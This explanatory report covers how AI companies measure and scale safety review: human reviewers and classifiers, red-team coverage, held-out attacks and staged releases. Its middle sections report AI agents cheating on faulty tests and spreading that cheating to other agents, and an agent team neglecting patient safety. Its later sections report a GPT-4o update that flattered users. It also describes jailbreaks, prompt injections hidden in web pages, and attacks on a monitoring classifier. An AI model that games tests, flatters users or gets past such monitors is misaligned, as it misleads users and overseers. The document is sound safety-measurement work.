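Long, repetitive work doesn't always make reviewers worse. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in the same order. If attention faded during a batch, both readers would be least alert for the same women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested whether reading in opposite orders would help. They randomised more than 37,000 batches from 46 screening centres, covering 1.19 million women.

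Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of the women when they read in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they read in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which rules out a gain of more than about four cancers per 10,000 women. Individual readers were about as likely to detect cancer in the 40th case as in the first.

The median batch had only 35 cases, and 40 cases take 20 to 30 minutes. But many readers worked through several batches in a row, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the same trial's data to follow them for up to 200 cases, about two hours' work for a typical reader. They counted cancers that appeared within three years of screening as misses. The readers' sensitivity didn't fall as they worked, and they raised fewer false alarms. Between the start of a session and the 200th case, the share of women they called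 back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and their average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, correct detections fell by 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases. The researchers couldn't rule out that readers had left difficult cases for later or that women at higher risk came earlier in the batches.

The mammogram readers may have done better than Mackworth's observers because a mammogram stays on the screen, while a jump of the clock hand was over in a moment. The readers also chose their own pace and breaks. A flag in a queue is more like a mammogram in these respects, but a permission request that interrupts other work is closer to the faulty gauges. Workload matters too. In a test with 22 airport baggage screeners, performance declined over time mainly when images arrived at a high rate.

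These results are consistent with the finding about rare targets. Cancer was just as rare at the end of a batch as at the beginning, so rarity could have caused misses throughout, regardless of reading order. A chatbot company that only compares its reviewers' first and last hours could therefore find no decline even if the reviewers miss many dangerous conversations all day.

### Planting known cases

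The company can measure those misses by planting cases among the ordinary flags, as the breast-cancer researchers did. Airports routinely add simulated threats to the bag images that screeners see. For the chatbot, staff could write conversations that experts agree are dangerous and attach realistic account details.

Suppose reviewers caught 80% of real dangers in the past, and the company wants to notice a fall to 60%. If they miss each planted case with probability m, independently of the others, the chance of exactly k misses among n cases is

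C(n, k) × mᵏ × (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. Adding these chances for every k from 16 to 50 shows how well a simple rule would work, namely to act if reviewers miss 16 or more of 50 planted cases:

| Share that reviewers now catch | Chance that the rule triggers |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3% |
| 70% | 43% |
| 60% | 90% |
| 50% | over 99% |

Fifty cases are enough to detect a fall to 60%, but the company would miss a fall to 70% more often than not. It would need about 180 cases to detect that smaller fall as reliably. The rule also assumes the company knows the old rate was 80%. If it has to estimate that rate from planted cases too, it needs about 80 cases in each period for an 80% chance of detecting the fall to 60%.

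Planting too many test cases at once would make dangerous cases more common than usual, which could improve the reviewers' performance during the test. Ten full-time reviewers read about 4,200 flags a week, of which about 33 are real if precision has fallen to 0.8%. Adding 50 planted cases in one week would more than double the number of dangerous ones. Spreading the same 50 over eight weeks would raise the dangerous share only from 0.8% to 0.9%, but the company would wait two months for a result. A team of a hundred could take all 50 in one week with a similarly small increase, so the test becomes faster as the product and its review team grow.

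Fifty cases split among ten reviewers is five each, which is far too few to judge any one reviewer. Evans and colleagues had the same limitation and treated all 14 radiologists as one observer.

The planted cases should include the kinds of danger that reviewers find hard to recognize. Suppose a company plants 25 explicit statements and 25 veiled ones, and reviewers catch all of the explicit ones but only 15 of the veiled ones. The overall catch rate is 80%. If all 50 had been explicit, the company would have measured 100% and missed the problem. The company should also plant harmless conversations that look worrying, because otherwise a reviewer who escalates everything would get a perfect score.

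Planted cases can also help separate the three causes of misses. If software places them at random points in each shift, a lower catch rate later in the shift is good evidence of tiredness. The vendor in Anthropic's study could have settled the question about session length this way. To test for excessive trust, the company can attach a wrong AI recommendation to some of the planted cases and compare the results with those for similar cases without one. If misses are equally common at all hours, and with or without a recommendation, that would suggest rarity or poor training.

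Reviewers must not act on a planted case as if a real person were in danger. In the hospital study, the software identified a case as planted only when a radiologist tried to enter a final abnormal report. The chatbot's software could do the same when a reviewer tries to contact the user. Staff should know that the company runs such tests, but not which cases are planted. All 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, and none reported recognising a planted case.

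Before the test starts, the company should write down what result will trigger a change, what that change will be, and who can make it. For example, it might decide that if reviewers miss 16 cases, a second person will read every flag and the company will accept no new users until reviewers pass another test. Otherwise, a manager under pressure to grow can always dismiss a bad result by claiming that this month's cases were unusually hard. If the company runs the test four times a year and nothing is wrong, the rule will cause a false alarm about once every eight years.

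Planted cases may not make reviewers better. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets. The only one that worked was giving people bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case.

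### Letting a classifier review instead

A classifier doesn't get tired, and engineers can test it on thousands of known cases in an afternoon. But a dangerous command that one copy of the classifier allows will probably get past the other copies too, whereas human reviewers tend to overlook different things from one another.

Adding a human reviewer helps only if people catch what the classifier misses. The counts from Anthropic's study show how often they did:

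| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, instead of six. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise as dangerous. The classifier alone would have stopped 89.0% of the commands, and adding the testers would have raised that to only 89.6%.

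Two AI systems can also share blind spots. The classifier that Anthropic described in March 2026 ran on a Claude model, as does the agent it checks. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't talk it into approving something. This doesn't help if both models learned the same mistake in training, such as reading too much permission into a vague request. The classifier also doesn't check edits to files inside the user's project, because the user can review and reverse them later. Those edits go unchecked if the user has stopped reviewing them.

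The company should therefore test the classifier with planted cases too, and keep some of them away from the engineers who tune it. Anthropic did this with Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier using some of the attacks, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were deliberately malicious, so the 7% doesn't measure how often the classifier misses an agent's honest mistakes.

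People who work alongside such a system may also lose skill. The evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for growths and software can highlight suspicious spots. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The study covered only examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after.

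The 95% confidence interval for this drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The patients before and after differed, for example in the share who were women. The researchers adjusted for the differences they measured, but Zhou warns that others may remain. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can affect how much they find.

A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it and after they gave it up. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences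 between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase. Given the uncertainty in the estimates, the experienced doctors' true rate could have fallen to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

Even if unaided skill declines, the software may be worth using. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with such software and 36.7% without it. The decline would do the most harm when the software fails or is unavailable. A company that relies on a classifier can prepare for that by having reviewers judge a random share of cases before they see its result. This gives them practice, and if some of those cases are planted, it also shows how well they would do without the classifier.

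## Planning red-team coverage for a larger user base

Planted cases show how well reviewers and classifiers handle known dangers. To find other dangers, companies use red-teaming, in which testers pick a harm that the system should prevent, try to cause it, and record what worked. The company groups similar failures, fixes them, and asks the testers to try again. Red-team coverage is the share of possible failures that the testers have tried to cause.

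A red team's failure to find problems means little unless you know who tested, what they tested and for how long. Suppose skilled testers need 50 hours on average to find a certain weakness. If they are equally likely to find it in any hour, a 10-hour test has an 82% chance of missing it, compared with about 2% for a 200-hour test. A team that never tests images, or has no Portuguese speaker, will miss failures that occur only with those inputs, however long it works.

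### Tester hours and user hours

One hundred testers who each work 40 hours put in 4,000 hours. If 100 million people each use the product for one minute a day, they put in about 1.7 million hours a day and pass the testers' total in under four minutes.

This comparison understates what the testers contribute, because they look for weak points while most users want a recipe or help with a letter. If an hour of testing is a thousand times as likely to expose a given weakness as an hour of ordinary use, the testers' 4,000 hours are worth more than two days of use by all 100 million people.

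But testers have that advantage only for failures they think to look for. Google's testers had little reason to ask how many rocks a person should eat. When a failure depends on a language, job or habit that no tester shares, an hour of testing may be less likely to expose it than an hour of ordinary use.

Some users deliberately look for weak points in the safeguards. In a product with 100 million users, if one in 100,000 spends an hour a day on this, those 1,000 people match 4,000 hours of red-team testing in four days. They can also tell one another what worked.

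### Estimating how many failures are still unseen

Testers can use their own records to roughly estimate how much they have missed. Suppose they have sorted 200 recorded failures into types, and 30 of those types appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate is that 30/200, or 15%, of further findings will be of new types. *STADS* (2018) applied the same estimate to undiscovered software bugs.

It works because 30 of the 200 findings are the only one of their type. If you picked one of the 200 at random, there would be a 15% chance that its type didn't appear among the other 199. The next finding should be of a new type about as often if the testers keep searching in the same way.

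The 15% is a share of findings, so you can't infer from it how many types remain undiscovered. If the testers found 200 failures in 4,000 hours, or one every 20 hours, they can expect a new type about every 133 hours. That rate could come from a few fairly common types or from thousands of rare ones.

Two red teams working separately can estimate the total number of failure types. If one finds 40 types, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, the second team found 30% of the first team's types. If it also found 30% of all types, there are about 100, and the two teams together have found 58% of them. The true coverage is probably lower, because both teams tend to find the easy types, which makes their lists overlap more and the estimated total too low.

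For ordinary use, the company can apply Good–Turing estimation to a random sample of conversations. If staff find 200 failures in 100,000 conversations, and 30 types of failure appear exactly once, the chance that the next conversation contains a new type is about 30 in 100,000. At 10 million conversations a day, about 3,000 a day would contain a type of failure absent from the sample. The extreme-value forecasts described earlier instead estimate how risky the worst query of a known kind might be.

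With only 200 findings, the estimate can be far off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound from earlier mathematical work that puts the true figure within about 36 percentage points of the estimate, with 95% confidence. This is the worst case, and the error will often be much smaller. But guaranteeing an error of at most five points would take over 10,000 findings.

The estimate also depends on how the company sorts its findings. It is 100% if every change of wording counts as a new type, since all 200 findings are then unique, and zero if everything goes under "harmful advice". A sensible rule is to count two failures as the same type if one fix would stop both. Repeats can also lower the estimate. If a tester submits 50 more versions of a familiar trick, it falls from 15% to 12%, even though nobody has explored anything new.

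### Deciding when to stop testing

A company that recalculates the estimate after every session and stops once the number looks low enough will tend to stop during a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound that stays valid however often the company checks it.

Their method resembles a betting game. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and wants to show that fewer than 1% of sessions reveal a new type of failure. At the largest stake, the gambler's money grows by 1% after each session without a new type and falls by 99% after each session with one. If the true rate is 1% or more, this bet is fair at best, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1%. This takes about 300 sessions in a row without a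 new type, the same number that the rule of three requires.

A gambler who bets smaller stakes isn't bankrupted by an occasional new type. Li and colleagues average over many stakes and starting points so the many discoveries early in testing don't ruin the calculation.

The researchers tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, using an AI judge to identify failures, which they sorted into 538 types. At the start, about 15% of sessions would have shown an unseen type of failure. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that this rate had dropped below 10%. Letting an AI model label most sessions reduced the number that needed a reliable check to 896, but raised the total to 8,943. Real use would probably require more, since the researchers kept drawing from one fixed collection, while real users keep producing new failures.

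Li and colleagues can also correct for a known difference between testing and later use. If Spanish is four times as common in real use as in the test, each new failure in Spanish counts four times. They can't do this for a group that the test left out entirely.

Attackers are even harder to plan for, because nobody knows what they will try. If the company has properly fixed every type of failure its testers found, every successful attack will be of a new type, and the testers' 15% doesn't show how long attackers will need to find one. The estimate also counts a silly answer the same as instructions for making a poison. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if a single failure could cause unlimited damage, no sampling method can put an upper limit on the expected harm from failures too rare to sample.

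### What recent red teams found

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the company's most intensive safeguard testing up to that point. Four private organisations tested the model's safeguards for more than a month before its release in July 2026. OpenAI also spent over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips searching for universal jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards on many kinds of forbidden requests. The best one found this way succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after further fixes.

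OpenAI addressed everything the four organisations found before launch. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix those too, and the institute expected that more testing would turn up similar ones. So the drop from 10% to zero is encouraging for one attack, but it is little evidence that other attacks will fail.

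Both groups of testers had help that real attackers lack, such as seeing immediately how the safety classifiers had labelled a message, so attackers would probably need longer than the institute did. OpenAI doesn't report how many people worked for the four organisations, how many hours they spent or how many distinct weaknesses they found. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether new types of weakness had become rare by launch.

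The time experts need to bypass a model's safeguards is more informative than a pass or fail. This time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, although every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the difference at 40-fold between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then the newest ChatGPT model. Six hours of expert work would deter most casual users, but if one person does the work and publishes the result, others can use it without repeating the work.

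Counts of failures are harder to interpret. The AI Security Institute reports dozens of vulnerabilities from its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic, and 62,000 from a test of AI agents it ran with the company Gray Swan. The second test may have been much broader, or it may have recorded the same weaknesses many times.

After a release, companies also have to work out which reported failures are real. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model. Kovacs describes a disputed case in SecurityWeek in which Anthropic, assessing its own product, concluded that some of a researcher's examples hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

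Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers more than their existing tools do, works on more tasks, takes less effort to use and is easier to discover. A jailbreak's severity can change even if the model stays the same. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to find the Log4j flaw would have been serious in December 2021, if no other tool could find it. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects that flaw.

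### Retesting with attacks the engineers haven't seen

After a fix, the company needs to know whether engineers have removed a weakness or only blocked the examples they saw. Suppose testers give the engineers 40 successful attacks, and the engineers adjust the filter until it catches all 40. To find out whether it also catches similar attacks, testers can try another 40 that they kept from the engineers, known as a held-out set.

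In Apollo Research's two-week test of the Claude Code classifier, described earlier, Anthropic strengthened the classifier between the two rounds of attacks, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public.

If a new classifier misses even a small share of the attacks the old one caught, that can cancel much of the gain. Suppose the old classifier missed 120 of 1,000 attacks. At the rates Apollo measured, the new one would catch half of those 120 but miss about 2% of the other 880, for a total of about 78 misses. A company that retested only the old failures would count 60.

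Anthropic's reported drop in misses from 12% to 7% covers both held-out attacks and ones it had already seen, so it may slightly overstate the improvement. The same testers wrote both sets during the same two weeks, and a team with different habits might have found attacks that the fix didn't cover. Because the attacks were synthetic, 7% isn't the miss rate in real use. Anthropic doesn't report whether the stronger classifier also blocks more harmless actions.

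Another outside test for Anthropic shows why a held-out test needs attacks that could succeed. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which material an agent reads, such as a web page, contains hidden instructions, and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models with the classifier on, but only 0.09% succeeded on average with it off, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Claude model, whereas a real attacker would tune them against the current one.

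A held-out set of attacks loses its value as a fresh test once engineers have seen it and adjusted the system, so testers have to keep writing new ones. The old attacks are still useful for checking that a fixed weakness hasn't returned. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company retested Astra on jailbreaks from earlier testing and also ran new automated searches.

### Failures that need many agents

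Growth can also create failures that no test of a single conversation or agent would reveal. As more people use AI agents, those agents increasingly read one another's work or compete for the same budget, calendar or code. Ten agents in a shared workspace form 45 pairs, while 256 form 32,640.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how cheating spreads. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that rejected correct code. The instructions forbade the kind of cheating that would pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

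Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, 7% cheated when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw those cheats in the record cheated anyway. A company that measured only the share of cheats the reviewer caught would have thought the safeguard was nearly perfect. To stop the cheating from spreading, it would also have needed to hide rejected cheats from other agents.

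Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating was at 12% after three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Size alone had little effect. In teams of 256 with an empty record, two of 159 agents cheated.

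No agent in the networks cheated on a second problem. In the smaller tests, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. The danger therefore depends heavily on the model and the task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

Because agents in a network influence one another, the 12 networks are closer to 12 independent cases than to 3,072. Even if all 12 had stayed honest, outbreaks could still occur in up to 22% of such networks, at 95% confidence.

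Agents can also make a team less safe by leaving problems to one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, running each setup about 30 times on each of five Claude models. One task was to write a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient. Meeting both requirements was impossible, so the agents had to choose what to sacrifice.

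With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's gap between team and single agent was three points, the smallest of the five. So a company can't predict a team's behaviour from a test of one agent, or even from a test of the same team on another task.

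In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Those differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and the single agent, but for a smaller share in the news task. Having agents review one another's code didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system. This brought most teams close to the single agent's level or above it.

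Agents that serve different users may not share a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of such agents with one coordinator acting for everyone, in 77 scenarios where the agents shared a computing budget, a queue for code changes, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. With the computing budget, teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator.

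As those teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The larger teams had different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop. Most of the failures were poor coordination rather than serious harm. But teams also honoured users' safety-related requests, such as an early meal because of a medication schedule, less often than the coordinator did.

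The remedy depended on the setting. In the computing budget setting, adding a team lead improved results at every team size. In group orders, letting only a lead check out rescued 47% of failed Opus 5 runs, but repeating the runs without changes rescued 46%. Many agents had placed the order before reading the other agents' messages, and blocking checkout until they had read them rescued 73%.

Such tests are expensive. Running 74 of the scenarios once with Opus 5 teams took about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. Few companies could repeat those runs enough times to measure a rare failure.

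### Dividing the effort

Suppose the chatbot company now has 10 million users, is about to offer agents, and can afford 4,000 hours of testing. It could start with this division:

| Area | Hours | What testers do | When to repeat it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known severe harms | 1,600 | Specialists try to cause each harm on a list | A new model, or a serious report from outside |
| Ordinary use | 600 | Staff look for new types of failure in random conversations | The share of new types stops falling |
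| New user groups | 1,000 | People from each group use the product for their own tasks, then try to break it | A new country, language or age group |
| Agent populations | 800 | Testers run groups of agents, some with a planted cheat or a shared budget | Agents gain a shared workspace, or their groups double in size |

The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, and no study has shown which split works best. Severe harms get the most hours because a random sample will almost never contain them. Ordinary use gets the fewest because deployment simulation can do much of the searching automatically. A company that doesn't offer agents can give the 800 hours set aside for them to the other areas.

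After each round, the company can move hours to the areas where testers are still finding new types of failure quickly, giving severe types more weight. If testers find a new type every 40 hours among new user groups and every 130 hours in ordinary use, the next hour should probably go to the new groups. The hours for severe harms shouldn't fall just because testers found nothing in one round, since attackers may have moved on to something the testers didn't try. In every area, testers should withhold some successful attacks from the engineers and use them in the retest.

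Red-team work doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of users. Testing a list of severe harms takes about as long for a million users as for a hundred million, while the work on new user groups grows with the number of groups. But a larger user base includes more attackers, so each round of testing goes out of date sooner. If one user in 100,000 attacks the product for an hour a day, attackers match 4,000 hours of testing in 40 days at 10 million users and in four days at 100 million. An annual exercise is far too slow at that scale, and the company needs some testers working on severe harms all year.

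## Staging a frontier model's release and deciding when to widen it

Even after thorough red-teaming, a developer has to choose who gets a model first and when to let more people in. These choices are hardest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because nobody yet has a record of how people use models this capable.

### From GPT-2 to 2026

The best-known early staged release was GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI first published a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It held back the full version, with 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released two intermediate sizes in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could download and keep each version,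 so OpenAI could not have withdrawn one after releasing it.

By 2026, the leading American developers ran their best models on their own computers, so they could limit the number of users rather than the size of the model, and could cut off access later.

In June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers the administration had approved, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had taken its new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Officials worried that hackers could exploit Mythos's ability to find software flaws. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, they let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 access for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic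 had presented as the safer of the two, stayed offline.

Later that year, companies limited access to their models themselves. On 30 September, Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts, to keep hackers from misusing it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, reported that Google planned to admit AI Ultra subscribers once it was satisfied that the model was robust. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Anthropic had held back Mythos for four months, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*.

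In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described two further delays. The company postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, it wanted time to secure the model's weights (its trained parameters) and improve its alignment, and was not responding to a security incident. Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the classifiers that detect misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applies the six weeks to the release, but in the quoted passage Amodei ties the release pause to improving the classifiers and gives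 no end date.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

All of these limits came before a wide release. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had first gone through a small trial, and OpenAI released it partly because of the results.

The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write replies, scoring them in several ways, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the effect of the main score, which had limited flattery, and that the ratings made this worse because users sometimes prefer agreement.

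Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of these tests measured sycophancy. Users who got the new version in a small trial seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The update had good scores, and OpenAI chose to launch it despite a few people's unease.

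The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week.

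The trial recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users enjoy being flattered, all three measures will favor a more flattering model. A trial ten times as large would only have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much people liked the update.

A much smaller test could have found the problem if it had targeted sycophancy. Suppose testers describe bad plans to both versions, such as quitting a job in a fit of anger, and the old version endorses 10% of them while the new one endorses 20%. With about 200 plans for each version, the testers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But they would have had to think to test for sycophancy, and OpenAI's researchers had discussed that risk for some time without making it part of the launch process.

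The trial was also too short. OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A person may like an encouraging answer at first and regret following it a month later.

After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the trial results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. It also planned an extra "alpha" phase for some updates, in which users could opt in to give direct feedback, and said it would announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

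The alpha phase should bring in written complaints that explain problems a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can't, though volunteers may differ from ordinary users. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so outsiders can't tell how much weight their unease deserved. But OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Spending a week investigating a vague objection before each one would have been a small burden compared with the harm of giving hundreds of millions of people bad advice for a weekend.

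### How large the next stage can be

OpenAI went from a small trial to all users in two days. A company that wants to widen a release more gradually needs a way to decide how much larger each stage should be.

Suppose a stage produces n sessions and none of them contains a certain kind of failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. If the next stage has k times as many sessions, it has kn of them, so the average number of failures it could bring is up to

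(3/n) × kn = 3k

Because n cancels out, a tenfold step can bring up to about 30 failures whether the company is going from 1,000 sessions to 10,000 or from 10 million to 100 million, and a twofold step can bring up to about six. These are averages at the highest failure rate that the clean stage couldn't rule out. Bad luck could push the count somewhat higher, to about ten after a doubling, but the true rate may be far lower.

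The calculation assumes that people notice each failure before the next decision. Some harms take longer to notice. A victim of fraud may not notice the loss until the next bank statement, and a user who follows bad medical advice may not fall ill for weeks.

Suppose the company expands use k-fold every week, but a failure takes two weeks to come to light. When it plans the next stage, the latest stage with full results is the one that ended two weeks ago. The next stage is k³ times as large as that one, so it could bring up to 3k³ failures. With a delay of d stages, the limit is 3k^(d+1).

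| | Doubling each week | Tenfold each week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible failures in the next stage, if people notice them at once | 6 | 30 |
| If they notice one week late | 12 | 300 |
| If they notice two weeks late | 24 | 3,000 |
| Steps from 10,000 conversations a week to 100 million | 14 | 4 |

The invented chatbot would take 14 weeks to grow from 1,000 users to 10 million by doubling, and four weeks by tenfold steps. The extra ten weeks matter little if a failure is mild and shows up immediately, but they matter a lot if harm is slow to appear, because tenfold steps can bring the product to full size before the first victims notice anything.

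The company could reduce the possible failures in the first week of a new stage by keeping each stage at the same size for two more weeks. With doubling, they would fall back to six and growth would take 42 weeks; with tenfold steps, they would fall back to 30 and growth would take 12 weeks.

If the model and its safeguards stay the same, the company can pool the sessions from all the earlier clean stages. When each stage is twice the size of the last, the pooled sessions nearly equal the number in the next stage, so the limit falls from six failures to about three. When each stage is ten times the size of the last, the limit falls only from 30 to 27. Each substantial change to the model restarts the count, which is a reason to hold minor improvements for a separate release.

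The same reasoning applies to a stage with one failure, but the upper bound is higher. One failure in n sessions is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4.7/n, so a next stage with ten times as many sessions could produce up to about 47 failures.

The company can also use the rule to decide how far to expand. If it can tolerate F failures in the next stage, k should be no more than F/3. A team that could handle six embarrassing answers in a week can double its users after a week with none. If even one failure would be intolerable, such as working instructions for a biological weapon, F is below one, and the next stage would have to be less than a third the size of the last. No number of clean sessions can then justify growth, so the company needs a different kind of evidence, for example that the model can't give useful help with such a weapon, or that several independent safeguards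 would each stop the attempt.

The rule wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from releasing the GPT-4o update widely, since every flattering conversation in the trial would have counted as problem-free. It also works only if the next stage's users resemble the previous stage's, which depends on how the company picks them.

### What each kind of stage can teach

Staff are usually the first users. They can give an agent real work on real files and report strange behaviour directly to a colleague, and the company can read their sessions more freely than customers' sessions. Their use won't show how teenagers or people in crisis use the model, and few staff will try to break it for criminal gain.

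Staff use can also be risky. Before a public release, OpenAI's employees use new models that can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). An error there could damage the systems the company uses to develop and run its models. Anthropic has also limited internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, and it is experimenting with a 14-day wait before using a newly trained frontier model for research on improving later ones.

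Vetted partners try the model on hard professional tasks that staff may not think of. The cyber defenders who received Mythos 5 could judge whether its findings about software flaws were correct, and could fix flaws in their own systems before most attackers had a comparable tool. But because a company chooses partners it trusts, this stage leaves out the untrusted users it most needs to learn about.

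Suppose 20 approved customers run a million sessions without a serious failure, and the public then runs a billion in the first week, a thousand times as many. Even if those customers were typical of the public, there could be up to 3,000 serious failures that week.

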